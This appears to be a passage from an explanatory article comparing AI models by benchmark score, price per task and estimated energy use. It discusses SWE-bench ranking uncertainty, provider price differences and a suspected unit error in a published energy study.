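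The best inexpensive model can differ between benchmarks. OpenAI charges the same token prices for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.1 Sol, apart from any difference in cache prices. The newer version gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on the Coding Agent Index, where it more often left important facts out of its answers to questions about code. A company that wants a cheap coding agent may therefore be better off with the older version, even though the newer one dominates it on the Intelligence Index.

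The ARC Prize leaderboard also plots scores against cost per task. Its benchmarks are puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples or, in the latest version, by exploring. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.96 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.2% at $3.47, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. However, Gemini scored lower than another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, on a test of office work.

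OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored 99.9% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 by September. Once several models score that high on a benchmark, only running time and cost can distinguish them.

### Thirteen leaders on SWE-bench Verified

Accuracy can fail to separate the leaders long before they reach 100%. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real software problems. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a list of 173 entries, two of which tied for first at 79.2%.

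To find out how much the ranking depended on the choice of problems, Xu and colleagues 5,000 times drew 268 of the 500 at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries again. The top three entries had a 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% chance of coming first. Thirteen entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks and formed a leading tier.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because an entry is more likely to come first if the problems happen to suit it. Xu and colleagues estimate this effect at 0.9 points. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the effect would take about four times as many problems. FrontierCode 2.0 has only 132 problems, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70.

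Someone choosing among the 13 could reasonably pick the cheapest, as with the four models that could not be told apart on the medical questions. But sharing a tier doesn't prove that the entries are equally good. With 500 problems, a true difference of a point or two is hard to detect, but it might still matter to a company that uses an agent for thousands of repairs.

### What a price includes

Electricity is probably a small part of the price of a task. Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes per task and cost $26.54. Even if each task had its own server with eight graphics cards, drawing 10 kW, the server would use about 7.4 kWh per task. At an assumed $0.10 per kWh, that electricity would cost 74 cents, less than 3% of the price. A very large model may need more than one server, but servers also handle many requests at once. The rest of the price covers hardware, research, staff and any profit, so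 a model that costs four times as much may not use four times the energy.

Companies can also change their prices without changing a model. Google sold Carbon at half price until 30 November, which would bring its cost per task down to about $3.88. Neon at its top setting then cost two thirds more than Carbon and scored one point higher, so neither dominated the other. When the discount ended, Neon became both better and cheaper. (At a lower setting, Neon already matched Carbon's score for slightly less than the discounted cost.)

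Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's "fast mode" generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. In a cost ranking, fast mode would count as using twice the resources, although its energy use could be more or less than double.

The same model can have several prices on the same day. On 18 November, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. Amazon and Microsoft charged the same for their standard service but 10% more for a US version, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

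Prices vary much more for open models, which any provider can run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B and found a 3.3-fold difference in price. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and services that used a more compact number format scored lower. A leaderboard with one row per model doesn't show these differences.

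The ranking also depends on how much text a customer sends and receives. Gao and colleagues ranked 78 services twice, once for chat, with three input tokens per output token, and once for answering questions from retrieved documents, with 20 input tokens per output token. Only three services made the top ten in both rankings. The rankings combine price with speed, quality and reliability, and the weights also differ between the two uses, so price explains only part of the difference.

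Unlike any estimate of energy, price is what users actually pay, and it is the quantity a company with a fixed budget needs to limit. It also includes the unnecessary tokens in long answers, and anyone can check it against a bill.

### Estimating energy from outside

Two projects try to estimate the energy that closed models use. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* bases its estimates on open models, which the group measured on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. It matches each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance and estimates its energy per token from their measured power curves. The estimate would be too high for a closed model that is much more efficient than any open one.

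The results include the server, idle capacity and cooling, and those for carbon emissions also include the manufacture of the hardware. They also depend on assumptions about the data centre. By default, the dashboard adds 45% to the computers' energy use for cooling and power distribution, and assumes that the electricity comes from gas generators on site.

The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens, so its figures mostly compare energy per token. Sustainable AI Group points out that actual energy use also depends on how much a model writes. Differences in output length can reverse a ranking. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens and GPT-6 Astra wrote 54 million, so Fable would use more energy for its output unless it used less than a fifth as much energy per token as Astra.

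*Token Arena* starts from the hardware instead. Leaving out a term that normally has no effect, its formula is

joules per token = rated power × utilisation × data-centre overhead / tokens per second.

Multiplying energy per token by the number of tokens and dividing by accuracy gives joules per correct answer. Where a provider doesn't disclose its utilisation, Gao and colleagues assume 70%. If the true figure were 35%, the true energy would be half the estimate. When in doubt, they choose assumptions that give higher estimates, but the ranking can still be wrong because the error can differ between providers. Throughput is also hard to estimate, because customers can time their own requests but can't see how many others share the hardware.

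For the 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, estimated energy ranges from 6.2 to 38.4 J per correct answer, a factor of 6.2. These estimates don't fit the rest of the published results. At 0.18 to 0.62 J per token, they imply at most 213 tokens per correct answer, but the published prices of $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens and $0.006 to $0.030 per correct answer imply at least 9,000.

The energy per correct answer is probably in kilojoules, not joules as published, which would make the two sets of figures compatible. Yang and Armour measured 1.5 Wh, or 5.4 kJ, per correct answer for the same model on AIME problems. A unit error would leave the ratio of 6.2 unchanged, but any comparison of the published joules with another study's measurements would be off by a factor of 1,000.
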